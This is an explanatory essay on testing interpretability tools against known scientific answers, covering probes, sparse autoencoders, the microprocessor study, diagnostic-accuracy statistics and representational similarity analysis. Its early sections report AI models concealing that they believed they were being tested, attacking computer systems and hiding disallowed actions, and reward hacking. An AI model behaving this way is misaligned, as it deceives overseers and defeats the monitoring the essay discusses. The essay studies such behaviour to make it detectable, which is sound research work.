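# Using scientific models with known ground truth to calibrate interpretability methods

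## Why interpretability tools need cases with a known answer

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks inside neural networks to work out what they have learned and how they arrive at their outputs. Engineers do not write a network's rules by hand. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does its task well, which produces a working system but no explanation of how it works. Researchers build interpretability tools to provide parts of that explanation, but the tools can be wrong. One way to find out how often is to test them on networks trained on scientific data, such as genomes, molecules or simulated fluids, where scientists already know a good deal about what there was to learn.

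One audit of a language model shows why interpretability tools need testing on cases with a known answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that turns a language model's internal numbers into sentences. One copy of the model describes the numbers in words, a second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the description, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, used the tool to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which, on the team's reading, Claude believed it was in a test and did not say so.

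The transcript can't be used to check that, because the finding is that the belief is missing from the transcript. Training rewards descriptions that are good enough to rebuild the numbers from, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't directly reward true ones. The paper also backs up its cases with other methods, including other interpretability techniques and variations of the prompt. This provides some support, but agreement between two instruments is weaker evidence if nobody has tested either of them on a known quantity. A tool that reported deception would have the same problem, because no independent record exists of when a model is representing deception.

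### What the tools produce

Suppose a language model reads film reviews and answers whether the reviewer liked the film. One review runs: "The plot is thin, but the acting saves it." For each word, at each of its many layers, the model computes a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. These are its activations, and the pattern they form is a representation. Favourable reviews might, for example, sit in one region of the space of possible activations and hostile ones in another. Printed out, an activation is just 0.31, −1.07, 0.02 and so on for pages, so the tools boil it down to something a person can use. (The figures in the next four paragraphs are invented.)

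A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to estimate one property from the activations. They collect a thousand reviews with star ratings, record the activations for each review, and fit a simple formula relating the activations to the ratings. For the review above, the probe outputs an estimated probability of, say, 0.81 that the reviewer liked the film.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. It needs no labels such as star ratings. Its output lists which features are active and how strongly. For example, 42 of 30,000 features might be active, with number 11,207 at strength 6.3. The features have no names, so someone reads the passages that activate number 11,207 most, finds grudging compliments, and names it "faint praise". That name is a guess, and most of what people later conclude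 from the feature depends on it.

An attribution method scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Here "saves" might get +0.6, "thin" −0.4 and "the" about zero.

In a causal intervention, researchers change a model's activations and measure the effect later in the model. For example, they might remove the pattern that the probe relies on, run the model again, and see its confidence in "liked it" drop from 80% to 35%. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the change affects the output, but it doesn't establish what the removed pattern represents.

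A probe for whether a reviewer liked a film is easy to check, because film reviews come with star ratings that soon expose a bad probe. No such ratings exist for whether a model is deceiving the user. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that SAEs, probes and steering vectors (patterns that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a particular direction) all need either a dictionary or labelled examples. So for probes, at least, missing labels make the tool harder to build as well as to check.

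Researchers disagree about which parts of a network to read. They took up SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In a famous example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts have to be separated before anyone can read them. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that the field misread this evidence, though Anthropic's interpretability team still described SAEs as a valuable tool in its June *Circuits Updates* (2026). By Cammarata's preliminary estimate, about 90% of the neuron responses in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, published in 2023, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. The models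 and tools changed in between, and Cammarata acknowledges that the new figure depends on the threshold for what counts as "one thing". Even so, when estimates can go from about 2% to 90% in three years, the field would benefit from an outside standard.

### What laboratories use them for

Interpretability tools are already in use despite these problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to fully understand a network's mechanisms and towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of that work is investigating why AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Another part is monitoring models. The easy way to do this is to read a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey expects that to become less informative, because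 Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Anthropic's production monitors now use tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

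A model's written reasoning is one of the few things we can compare with a reading of its activations. As that reasoning becomes less informative, we need interpretability tools more but have fewer ways to check them.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) gave up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of problems where they could measure progress on proxy tasks, which are stand-ins with results that researchers can score. This is sensible, but a good score shows that a tool was useful on the proxy task, which is weaker than showing that its description of the network was true.

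*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the company Goodfire, addresses the question of truth more directly. It concerns models that collect the reward for a task without doing what the task intended, for instance by copying a solution from memory. Goodfire found this in 50 to 96% of runs, across three open models and three benchmarks. It also compared average activations on simple made-up coding examples, found a pattern that accompanies the cheating, and built probes that catch cases missed by monitors of written reasoning. To test whether the pattern is a real concept rather than an accident of the examples, Goodfire looked, among other checks, at which internet texts activate it most. They include a passage about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during the speed test. The match is striking, but Goodfire is inferring what a component is for from what it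 responds to, as neuroscientists have done with brain cells for decades.

### The microprocessor study

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested that inference and several others on a system with a known answer. They applied standard methods for analysing brains to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari games console. A team called Visual6502 had already removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and traced the connections of 3,510 transistors, accurately enough to simulate the chip and run old games on it. The chip was attractive because, as Jonas said in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, "unlike anything in biology, we understand it on every level".

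Electrical engineering students learn what a good explanation of such a chip looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts the instruction needs, such as the unit that adds the contents of two registers (small stores for numbers). That unit is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording tested whether brain-analysis methods would find any of this. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as an animal's behaviours, and a transistor switching on as a nerve cell spiking.

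"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" disabled a simulated chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 all three games failed. Of the few hundred others, 186 stopped exactly one game. These transistors do small general jobs, such as a step in an addition, that one game needed to start up and the others didn't. A neuroscientist with the same result from a brain might conclude that it has cells specific to Donkey Kong. For the chip, that reading would be false, even though the experiment was causal and the measurements were correct.

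Jonas and Kording also plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few switched on much more often at some brightness levels than at others, with curves much like those researchers publish for cells in the visual system. The paper shows five of these transistors, and the chip's design is known well enough to establish that none is directly related to the pixel's brightness. The pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game.

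Other methods did somewhat better. An algorithm that sorted transistors into "cell types" by their connections found groups with real roles, such as the ones that hold a stored value. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups didn't show how the chip computes. Granger causality, a test of whether one signal's past helps to predict another signal's future, correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds running results. But it also wrongly reported communication between two independent parts of the decoder, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's obvious influence on the registers. Average activity over patches of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. Pairs of transistors were barely correlated while large groups varied together, also as in brains, but this pattern gave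 little insight into function.

Finally, Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six underlying signals and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some of the six tracked the chip's two-phase clock, and one tracked the switching between reading and writing memory. So the method found real variables, but knowing that a chip has a clock does little to explain how it adds. They also report choosing six signals by hand because that number gave the most interpretable result. Someone who didn't already know the chip's signals might well do the same, and couldn't tell whether the choice had helped.

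The study has its limits. The games did little more than start up, the methods were textbook ones used in a way the paper itself calls naive, and a chip that a small team designed over a few years differs from both a brain and a trained network. Whether the results added up to a "satisfying understanding" was also a matter of judgement, so the study gives no error rate for any method. Its lesson still carries over, because the outputs looked very much like published findings about brains, and telling the true ones from the misleading ones required the wiring diagram. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, by other neuroscientists, also calls it crucial to the experiment that the answer was known beforehand.

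These methods closely resemble those used to study neural networks. Disabling a transistor is a causal intervention. Plotting its activity against brightness is similar to naming a feature after the passages that activate it, and compressing the activity of thousands of transistors into six signals loosely resembles what an SAE does. Jonas and Kording recommended the chip as a testbed for neuroscience because a method that fails on a simple processor is unlikely to work on a brain. The same reasoning applies to methods intended for language models.

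### Where a known answer can come from

For neural networks, researchers can get something like the wiring diagram in three ways.

Researchers can build a network with a known answer by working out an algorithm by hand and translating it into the network's weights. They then know everything the network computes, as they do for the 6502 microprocessor. The drawback is that a handwritten network may not look much like a trained one.

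Researchers can create a case with a known answer by training a model organism, which is a language model deliberately given a hidden trait for an investigator to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their tool this way, and automated investigators equipped with it beat the baselines. Researchers who train a model organism know which trait they aimed for, but they know much less about how the network represents it. A deliberately trained trait may also be represented differently from one that arose on its own.

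Researchers can also leave the training unchanged and take the known answer from a science that studies the same data. For example, a model trained on the DNA of thousands of species isn't told how they are related, but biologists have worked that out independently. If the model has learned the evolutionary tree, a good tool should find it, and the tree is detailed enough to score the tool's output branch by branch. The proposal is to use such cases for calibration, measuring how often a tool is right and wrong before anyone relies on it where there is no known answer. A researcher who applies SAEs to models of single cells put the argument this way in 2026: "Biology gives you the ground truth that language lacks." Someone who finds what looks like a circuit in a language model often has nothing outside the model to compare it with, whereas a circuit in a cell model can be compared with decades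 of molecular biology, including catalogues of known pathways and experiments that switched genes off and recorded the effects.

Biology establishes only what is in the data, not what the network has learned. A network can predict DNA quite well without having learned the tree, or by relying on something that correlates with it, such as how often certain short strings of letters appear in each genome. So when a tool finds nothing, the tool may have failed, or there may have been nothing in the network to find.

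## From a scientific fact to an error rate for a tool

Separating four claims that people often confuse makes it easier to tell whether a tool failed or the network had nothing for it to find. For example, a protein might switch on a particular gene, and a network might be trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells.

1. The fact holds in the world. The protein really does switch on the gene.
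2. The training data carry the fact. In the training cells, the gene tends to be active when the protein is around.
3. The activations encode the fact. Someone with the right formula could recover the relationship from them.
4. The model uses the fact. The relationship makes a difference to the network's predictions.

Biologists can show by experiment that the protein switches on the gene, but this doesn't establish that the network uses that relationship. The training cells might come from a tissue where the gene is always silent. The network might have found an easier way to make its predictions. Or the activations might contain the relationship without later parts of the network using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as "leftover" information from earlier processing.

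When a tool's output doesn't match the science, the error may be in the network rather than the tool. *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* tested models trained on protein sequences and found that they were good at filling in hidden parts of a sequence but consistently failed to recover evolutionary trees. Phyla, a model that the same team trained directly on trees, beat the next best model by 13% at reconstructing them. The sequences therefore contained at least some of the structure that the older models missed, and a tool that found no tree in one of those models might well be right.

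The science can also be incomplete. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) points out that databases of regulatory relationships between genes contain only a fraction of the true ones, and that these relationships vary with context. If a tool reports a real relationship that the database lacks, a researcher scoring against the database will count it as a mistake.

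### Reading a property that the network never computes

The hardest gap to close is between showing that a model encodes a fact and showing that it uses that fact. Goodfire found that distances between species inside the DNA model Evo 2 follow their distances on the evolutionary tree. In an online discussion of this finding, one commenter objected that it doesn't show that the model computes anything about evolution.

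In a simplified model of evolution, genomes change only by swapping single letters of DNA. Each genome can be written as a list of numbers, one per position, with a code for each of the four letters. Species that split long ago have had more time to pick up changes, so their lists differ in more places. The distances between the lists therefore follow the evolutionary tree very well, even though the lists are just the genomes written out as numbers.

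The commenter's other example was a computer game. A tired player presumably reacts late and makes more mistakes, which leaves traces throughout the game's memory. Given enough recordings labelled "tired" and "rested", someone could probably train a simple probe to tell them apart from the memory alone. Yet the program has no variable for tiredness, and its code never computes it. Nobody in the discussion had run this experiment, but it's hard to see why it would fail.

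The researcher whose article started the discussion replied that the tree in Evo 2 lies on a surface that takes up only a few of the activations' thousands of dimensions, and that a network probably uses a relationship it represents so compactly.

The commenter agreed that this was evidence but thought it was weak, because the same thing would probably show up in a network that didn't use the tree. The argument relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. If you project points from a high-dimensional space onto a random space with far fewer dimensions, the distances between them stay roughly the same. So if the tree is readable from the full activations, it should also be readable from a small random projection of them.

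How far this answers the reply depends on how small the slice is. By a standard version of the lemma, keeping every squared distance among 2,000 species within 20% of its true value takes about 1,750 dimensions, which is too many to call compact. A rough correlation with the tree needs far fewer. A structure of about ten dimensions that preserved the distances closely would be harder to explain away, so a useful test would compare it with random slices of the same size. The commenter doubted that anyone had made this comparison. Even a structure that preserved the distances better than random slices might only reflect the data, because if genomes differ mainly in a handful of ways, the activations probably will too.

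Neuroscientists have had much the same argument. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) criticises the "decoder's dictum", the idea that if you can decode information from brain activity, you have strong evidence that the activity represents it. Its best examples come from the visual system, where researchers already know a good deal about what the cells do. Most cells in area MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion at all. Yet decoders applied to brain scans read motion more reliably from the primary visual cortex, so someone who trusted them would rank the two areas in the wrong order.

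A decoder can succeed even when the system uses a different code from the one being decoded. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which a decoder recovered the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form. This works because one form maps systematically onto the other.

### Experiments on the gap

Researchers can change a neural network's activations to test directly whether it uses a piece of information. Huang and Chang (2025) did this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* with an image model trained to count black shapes on a grid. The model keeps separate activations for each patch of the image, plus a summary from which it gives its answer. Huang and Chang ran the model on pairs of images with different counts and copied activations from one run into the other to see whether the answer changed.

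In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the patches containing shapes with more than 90% accuracy, but copying those activations from one image to another had no effect on the model's answer. In the middle layers the probe was much less accurate, yet copying the activations of a single shape could change the answer from one to two. So a probe can miss information that affects the answer, as well as detect information that doesn't.

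*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a language model. The conversation partner's level of expertise was easiest to read at layer 8, but changing it had no effect until near layer 36. The experiment covered one model and 28 base conversations, so the exact layers don't mean much.

The results aren't always so stark. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) took a probe for whether a statement is true and broke it down into features with a sparse autoencoder. Of the 100 features the probe weighted most, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's own True or False answer was most sensitive. In the headline result, removing shared features changed up to 27% of answers, against 6% for the same number of probe-only features. On statements not used to choose the features, the gap was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%, and removing random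 features changed 1%, so the probe-only features did have some effect on the answer, though less than the shared ones.

Kendiukhov ran a comparable test on Geneformer, a single-cell model. It has 324 attention heads, components that control how much the processing of one gene draws on each of the others. Kendiukhov ranked the heads by how well they matched a database of known regulatory relationships, then switched off the top 50. The test measured how well the model's attention patterns predicted which genes respond when experimenters suppress another gene, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell from 0.704 to 0.701, which wasn't a statistically significant drop. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it significantly, to 0.697.

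Switching off the heads that look most like biology also disturbed Geneformer's raw outputs 23 times as much as switching off an equal number of random heads. Kendiukhov cites this to show that the intervention worked. It also means that Geneformer uses these heads, even if this particular prediction doesn't depend on them.

A claim that a model uses a fact therefore has to name the task it uses the fact for. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal that a pattern represents a property only relative to a task. The pattern has to carry information about the property, and the system has to use that information to do the task. This makes claims about representation less general, as the paper objects, but it is an advantage for scoring a tool. A researcher can check whether a model uses a fact to predict the next letter of DNA, but it's much less clear how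 anyone would check whether the model uses the fact when no task is specified.

### Sensitivity, false positives and the likelihood ratio

Suppose a researcher has chosen the task and wants to score a tool. (The figures in this example are invented.) Scientists know 200 relevant facts, and an independent test finds that the model uses 150 of them but not the other 50. The tool reports 110 of the 150 used facts and 10 of the 50 unused ones.

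The tool reports 110 of the 150 facts the model uses, a sensitivity of 73%. It also reports 10 of the 50 facts the model doesn't use, a false-positive rate of 20%. Dividing the sensitivity by the false-positive rate gives a likelihood ratio of 3.7, so the tool is 3.7 times as likely to report a fact the model uses as one it doesn't.

You multiply your prior odds by the likelihood ratio to get your new odds. If you thought it was even odds that the model used some fact, a report from the tool, with its ratio of 3.7, moves you to 3.7 to 1, or about 79%. If you started out thinking it very unlikely, as with rare targets, you may still think so afterwards. A ratio of 1 leaves your odds unchanged. In these terms, the commenter was saying that compact structure has a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

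If the researcher skipped the independent test and compared the tool's reports only with the science, the tool would score 60%, because it reported 120 of the 200 known facts. That score would wrongly count 10 reports as correct and 40 omissions as errors, because the model doesn't use any of those facts. A useless tool that reported every fact on the list would score 100%.

The naive comparison can't produce a false-positive rate either, because it counts all 200 facts as present in the model. Measuring that rate requires cases where the information is known to be absent from the model. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) found such cases in its data. It tested attribution methods on brain scans where the target related to a known region. Earlier analysis had suggested that the image more than 2 cm outside that region held effectively no information about the target, so the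 paper counted strong highlights there as false positives. A model can't use information that its input doesn't contain. Networks with random weights also provide such cases.

These cases are probably too easy, though. A tool could pass all of them and still report facts that a network encodes but doesn't use, as in the game example. Catching that mistake requires facts that are in the data, and preferably in the activations, but don't affect the output.

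Estimating the tool's false-positive rate also takes a fair number of unused facts. With only 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%. Even if the tool's sensitivity were known exactly, the likelihood ratio could range from about 2 to 6.5.

### When the reference is wrong too

The example so far assumes that the independent test is always right. Medical researchers can rarely assume this about their reference tests, and they have worked out what happens when they treat an imperfect test as perfect.

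Bacterial culture, for instance, is a standard way to detect campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning. It almost never gives a false alarm but misses a fair number of infections. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, a study of 623 patient samples, found that using culture as the standard made all the newer tests look less accurate than they were. When a newer test detected an infection that culture had missed, the comparison counted that result as a false positive.

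The same would happen to the interpretability tool. Suppose the model uses 150 of the 200 facts, but the independent test misses 10% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the other 50. The test then marks 140 facts as used, 5 of them wrongly, and 60 as unused, 15 of them wrongly. The effect on the tool's score depends on whether the tool and the test tend to make the same mistakes.

| | Perfect reference | Imperfect reference, unrelated mistakes | Imperfect reference, shared mistakes |
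|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's reports among facts marked used | 110 of 150 | 100 of 140 | 115 of 140 |
| Tool's reports among facts marked unused | 10 of 50 | 20 of 60 | 5 of 60 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 73% | 71% | 82% |
| Apparent false-positive rate | 20% | 33% | 8% |
| Apparent likelihood ratio | 3.7 | 2.1 | 9.9 |

The tool is the same in every column. When its mistakes are independent of the test's, it looks worse than it is. In the extreme case, shown in the last column, the tool misses every used fact that the test misses and reports every unused fact that the test wrongly flags, which makes it look almost three times as informative as it is.

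Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give the general formulas. Write *a* for the tool's true sensitivity and *b* for its true false-positive rate. Let *p* be the share of facts that the model uses and *q* the share that the reference marks as used. The reference wrongly flags a share *c* of the unused facts and misses a share *d* of the used ones. If the mistakes are independent, then:

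apparent sensitivity = *a* − (1 − *p*) × *c* × (*a* − *b*) / *q*

apparent false-positive rate = *b* + *p* × *d* × (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *q*)

For any tool better than chance, *a* is larger than *b*, so both errors make the tool look worse. In the example the false-positive rate is distorted most, because the 15 used facts that the test missed are in a group of only 60. When the tool's mistakes and the test's are positively correlated, a further term makes both figures look better, and this effect can easily be larger than the first. In a constructed example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a correlation of 0.4 among people with the disease raises a new test's apparent sensitivity from 80% to 96%.

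If you know the reference's error rates, you can correct for them. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of positive results is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and worked out the adjustment. You subtract the false-positive rate from the share of positives, then divide by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. The invented tool reported 60% of the facts, so the adjusted figure is (60 − 20) / (73.3 − 20) = 75%, which is the share the model really uses.

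*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues) applies the method to rapid HIV tests among pregnant women in East Africa. Of 225 women, 12 (5.3%) tested positive, and the correction lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. But the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 women without HIV. The correction also assumes that the error rates from that study hold for the new group. Applying a tool calibrated on one network to another would require the same assumption.

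Often nobody knows the reference's error rates. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate them without a perfect standard. You apply both the new test and the reference to two groups, one in which the disease is more common than in the other. The pattern of agreement and disagreement is enough to estimate both tests' error rates and how common the disease is in each group. Their example compares two tuberculosis tests in a school district, where few people had the disease, and a sanatorium, where most did. They estimated that the newer test missed 3.1% of cases, close to the 3.3% that other researchers had found in patients with a confirmed infection.

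An interpretability version might apply two tools to two networks, one using many more of the known facts than the other. But the method requires each tool to have the same error rates on both networks, and the tools' mistakes to be independent once you know whether the network uses the fact. Hui and Walter thought independence reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their own example used two skin tests, both on the arm, where the assumption looks doubtful. You can't check this assumption from the data, because two tests in two groups yield six independent numbers, and the method uses all six to estimate its six unknowns.

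### Finding a test with an unrelated basis

Most interpretability methods are more like the two skin tests. Suppose the tool is a probe for evolutionary distance, and the "independent" test removes the pattern the probe reads and checks whether the model's predictions change. If the probe actually reads how often certain short strings of DNA occur, the test will remove that information instead. The predictions will get worse, and both methods will wrongly indicate that the model uses the tree. This is the case in the last column of the table, and it arises from using one interpretability method to check another.

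Adding more tools doesn't necessarily help. *DECODE* (2026) has several automated systems explain the same SAE feature and treats their agreement as a sign of reliability. It acknowledges that they may agree because they share biases, so it adds separate scoring methods as a second check. That helps only if the scoring methods err in different cases from the explainers. The campylobacter researchers also had to deal with shared errors, and their best-fitting model allowed for dependence among three of the tests, which all used the same immunological technique.

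Causal methods are also an imperfect standard. They leave open what the changed activations represent, and they sometimes fail. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) examines such failures, though it argues that causal methods at least tend to produce claims that evidence could refute.

Behavioural evidence reduces the circularity because it doesn't involve the activations. The counting model got every test image right, so its answers must depend on the number of shapes, or on something that matched the number in all of those images.

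A researcher could take the measurements from a real cell, change only the level of the protein, and see whether the network's prediction for its gene moves in the right direction. The researcher would then repeat this with other proteins that tend to appear alongside the gene but don't regulate it. If only the real regulator moves the prediction, the network is probably using the relationship. Flaws in how probes or SAEs read activations can't affect this result, so it provides an independent check on those methods.

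Behavioural tests have error rates too. They miss facts that a model uses only in situations nobody tested. If the comparison proteins are badly chosen, the network may pass the test by relying on a correlation that the researcher didn't rule out, quite possibly the same one that misled the probe.

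## How representational similarity analysis works

Counting hits and false alarms works for facts that a tool can report one at a time, such as which protein switches on which gene. An evolutionary tree is harder to score that way because it gives a distance between every two species. A network that had learned the tree might arrange its activations to match those distances without any single number representing "mammal" or "bird". Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the whole arrangement with the tree.

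Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed the method in *Representational similarity analysis* to compare brain activity with computer models of the brain, and one kind of brain recording with another. A scanner measures small blocks of tissue, an electrode can pick up a single cell, and a model has artificial units, so nobody knows which measurement in one system corresponds to which in another. The method therefore compares distances between responses instead of matching units. For example, it can test whether two pictures that produce similar responses in the brain also produce similar responses in the model, without requiring knowledge of what any unit does.

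*A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to "second-order isomorphism", an older proposal in psychology that relationships among mental representations match relationships among the things they represent. A thought about a square needn't be square, but thoughts about two similar shapes should be similar.

The distances can also come from a theory. For example, a tree of species has no activations, but you can compare the distances between species on the tree with the distances between a network's representations of those species.

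### Four species, six distances

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a DNA model's activations reflect the relationships among four invented species, A, B, C and D. The researcher feeds the model the same set of genes from each species, records the activations at one layer, and averages them for each species. The resulting list of numbers is the species' embedding.

The next step is to choose a measure of distance and apply it to every pair of embeddings. The result is a representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM, a table with a row and a column for each species. Each species has a zero on the diagonal, because its distance from itself is zero, and every other distance appears twice. That leaves *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distances for *n* species, or six for four species.

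The researcher then builds a second RDM from the tree by adding up the branch lengths between each pair. On this tree, A and B each have a branch of length 1 to their common ancestor. C has a branch of length 1 and D has a branch of length 2 to theirs, and a branch of length 4 joins the two ancestors. The distance from A to D is therefore 1 + 4 + 2 = 7.

| Pair | Tree distance | Embedding distance | Tree rank | Embedding rank |
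|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| C–D | 3 | 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| A–C | 6 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| B–C | 6 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 4 |
| B–D | 7 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 5 |
| A–D | 7 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 6 |

The last step is to correlate the two columns of distances. There's usually no reason to expect that doubling the distance on the tree will double the distance between embeddings, so Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend comparing only the order of the distances. Spearman's correlation does this. It replaces each distance by its rank, with tied distances sharing the average of their ranks, and then computes an ordinary correlation. If *r* and *s* are a pair's two ranks, and *m* is the mean rank, then:

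ρ = Σ(*r* − *m*)(*s* − *m*) / √[Σ(*r* − *m*)² × Σ(*s* − *m*)²]

Here that is 16.5 / √(16.5 × 17.5), or 0.97.

Spearman's correlation slightly favors theories with ties. The tree puts A and B at equal distances from C, so it doesn't predict which is closer and can't be wrong about it. In a simulation by Nili and colleagues, two simplified theories with many ties scored significantly higher than the theory that had generated the data. Van den Bosch and colleagues recommend a variant, ρa, which is the average correlation after breaking the ties at random. For the four species, ρa is 0.94.

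### Choosing a distance

Two common choices are Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points, and cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between them as seen from zero. For two lists of activations *x* and *y*:

Euclidean distance = √Σ(*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

cosine distance = 1 − Σ*xᵢyᵢ* / (√Σ*xᵢ*² × √Σ*yᵢ*²)

Cosine distance and Euclidean distance can rank pairs of activations differently. The activations (1, 2) and (2, 4) point in the same direction, so their cosine distance is 0, but their Euclidean distance is 2.2. The activations (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a larger cosine distance, 0.2, but a smaller Euclidean distance, 1.4.

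The embedding distances in the table are cosine distances. They couldn't be Euclidean, because the route from A to D through C is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, which is shorter than the direct distance of 0.9. Cosine distance allows this because it equals half the squared Euclidean distance between embeddings scaled to length 1. Both measures use straight lines through activation space, whereas the work on Evo 2 described later measures along a curved surface.

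Neuroscientists have often used correlation distance, which is cosine distance after subtracting each list's own mean. Van den Bosch and colleagues warn that it can mislead when an input produces almost no response. Two such responses are mostly noise, so they are uncorrelated and look far apart, even though nobody could distinguish them using the measurements.

No measure is right for every purpose, so researchers can try several and report whichever gives the highest correlation. To avoid this, a researcher using RSA to calibrate a tool should choose the measure and the layer before looking at the tree, or choose them on one set of species and test on another.

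### Centred kernel alignment

Machine-learning researchers often use a close relative of RSA called centred kernel alignment (CKA). *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for comparing neural networks. *RL's Razor* (2025), a paper on why some kinds of training make models forget less, gives the same formula.

CKA starts from similarities instead of distances. For each pair of inputs, you multiply the two lists of activations together number by number and add up the results. This gives a table *K* for the first system and a table *L* for the second. You then centre each table by subtracting the row mean and the column mean from every entry and adding back the overall mean. If *K̄* and *L̄* are the centred tables, then:

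CKA = Σ*K̄ᵢⱼL̄ᵢⱼ* / √(Σ*K̄ᵢⱼ*² × Σ*L̄ᵢⱼ*²)

The sums run over every entry, including the diagonal. This version is called linear CKA, and other versions replace the multiplication with a different measure of similarity. *RL's Razor* also describes a variant that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both systems. This would suit a researcher who cares more about whether a model places close relatives together than about how far it places bacteria from mammals.

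To compute CKA for the four species, you can treat the tree distances as squared distances and convert them to similarities. This gives 0.98, close to the Spearman correlation. But the two measures have different chance levels. Over all possible shuffles of the species' names on the tree, the Spearman correlation averages 0, while CKA averages 0.58. Linear CKA can't be negative, and with few inputs even unrelated systems score well above zero.

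Rotating all the activations together, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves both CKA and an RDM's ranking of Euclidean distances unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that also ignores stretching the activations more in some directions than in others gives almost any two sets of activations the same score when a network has at least as many activations as there are inputs. With 2,000 species and 4,000 activations, such a measure couldn't distinguish a trained network from a random one. Ignoring only rotation and overall scale has a drawback too, because networks doing the same job can have different similarity tables, as Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*.

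### Why six distances are not six observations

The correlation of 0.97 is high, but the usual significance test wrongly assumes that the six distances are independent observations. Species A appears in three of the six pairs, so contamination in its DNA sample would distort three distances at once. The tree distances also depend on each other because all six are calculated from the same five branch lengths.

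The problem gets worse with more species. Two thousand species have 1,999,000 distances between them, but only 2,000 embeddings, and a fully branching tree that joins them has 3,997 branches. If you treated the distances as independent observations, a correlation of 0.0014 would be statistically significant.

The Mantel test avoids this by shuffling the species instead of the distances. You keep the embedding distances fixed, reassign the species' names on the tree, and recompute the correlation. If the embeddings had nothing to do with the tree, the true assignment would tend to score no higher than any other. The *p*-value is the share of assignments, including the true one, that score at least as high as the true one. Nili and colleagues call this procedure stimulus-label randomisation.

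Four names can go on the tree in 24 ways. The true assignment scores 0.97, and so does the one that swaps A and B, because A and B are equally far from each of the others on the tree. The next best assignments, which exchange the pair A–B with the pair C–D, score 0.68. So *p* is 2/24, or 0.083, and it can't be lower with this tree, however well the embeddings match.

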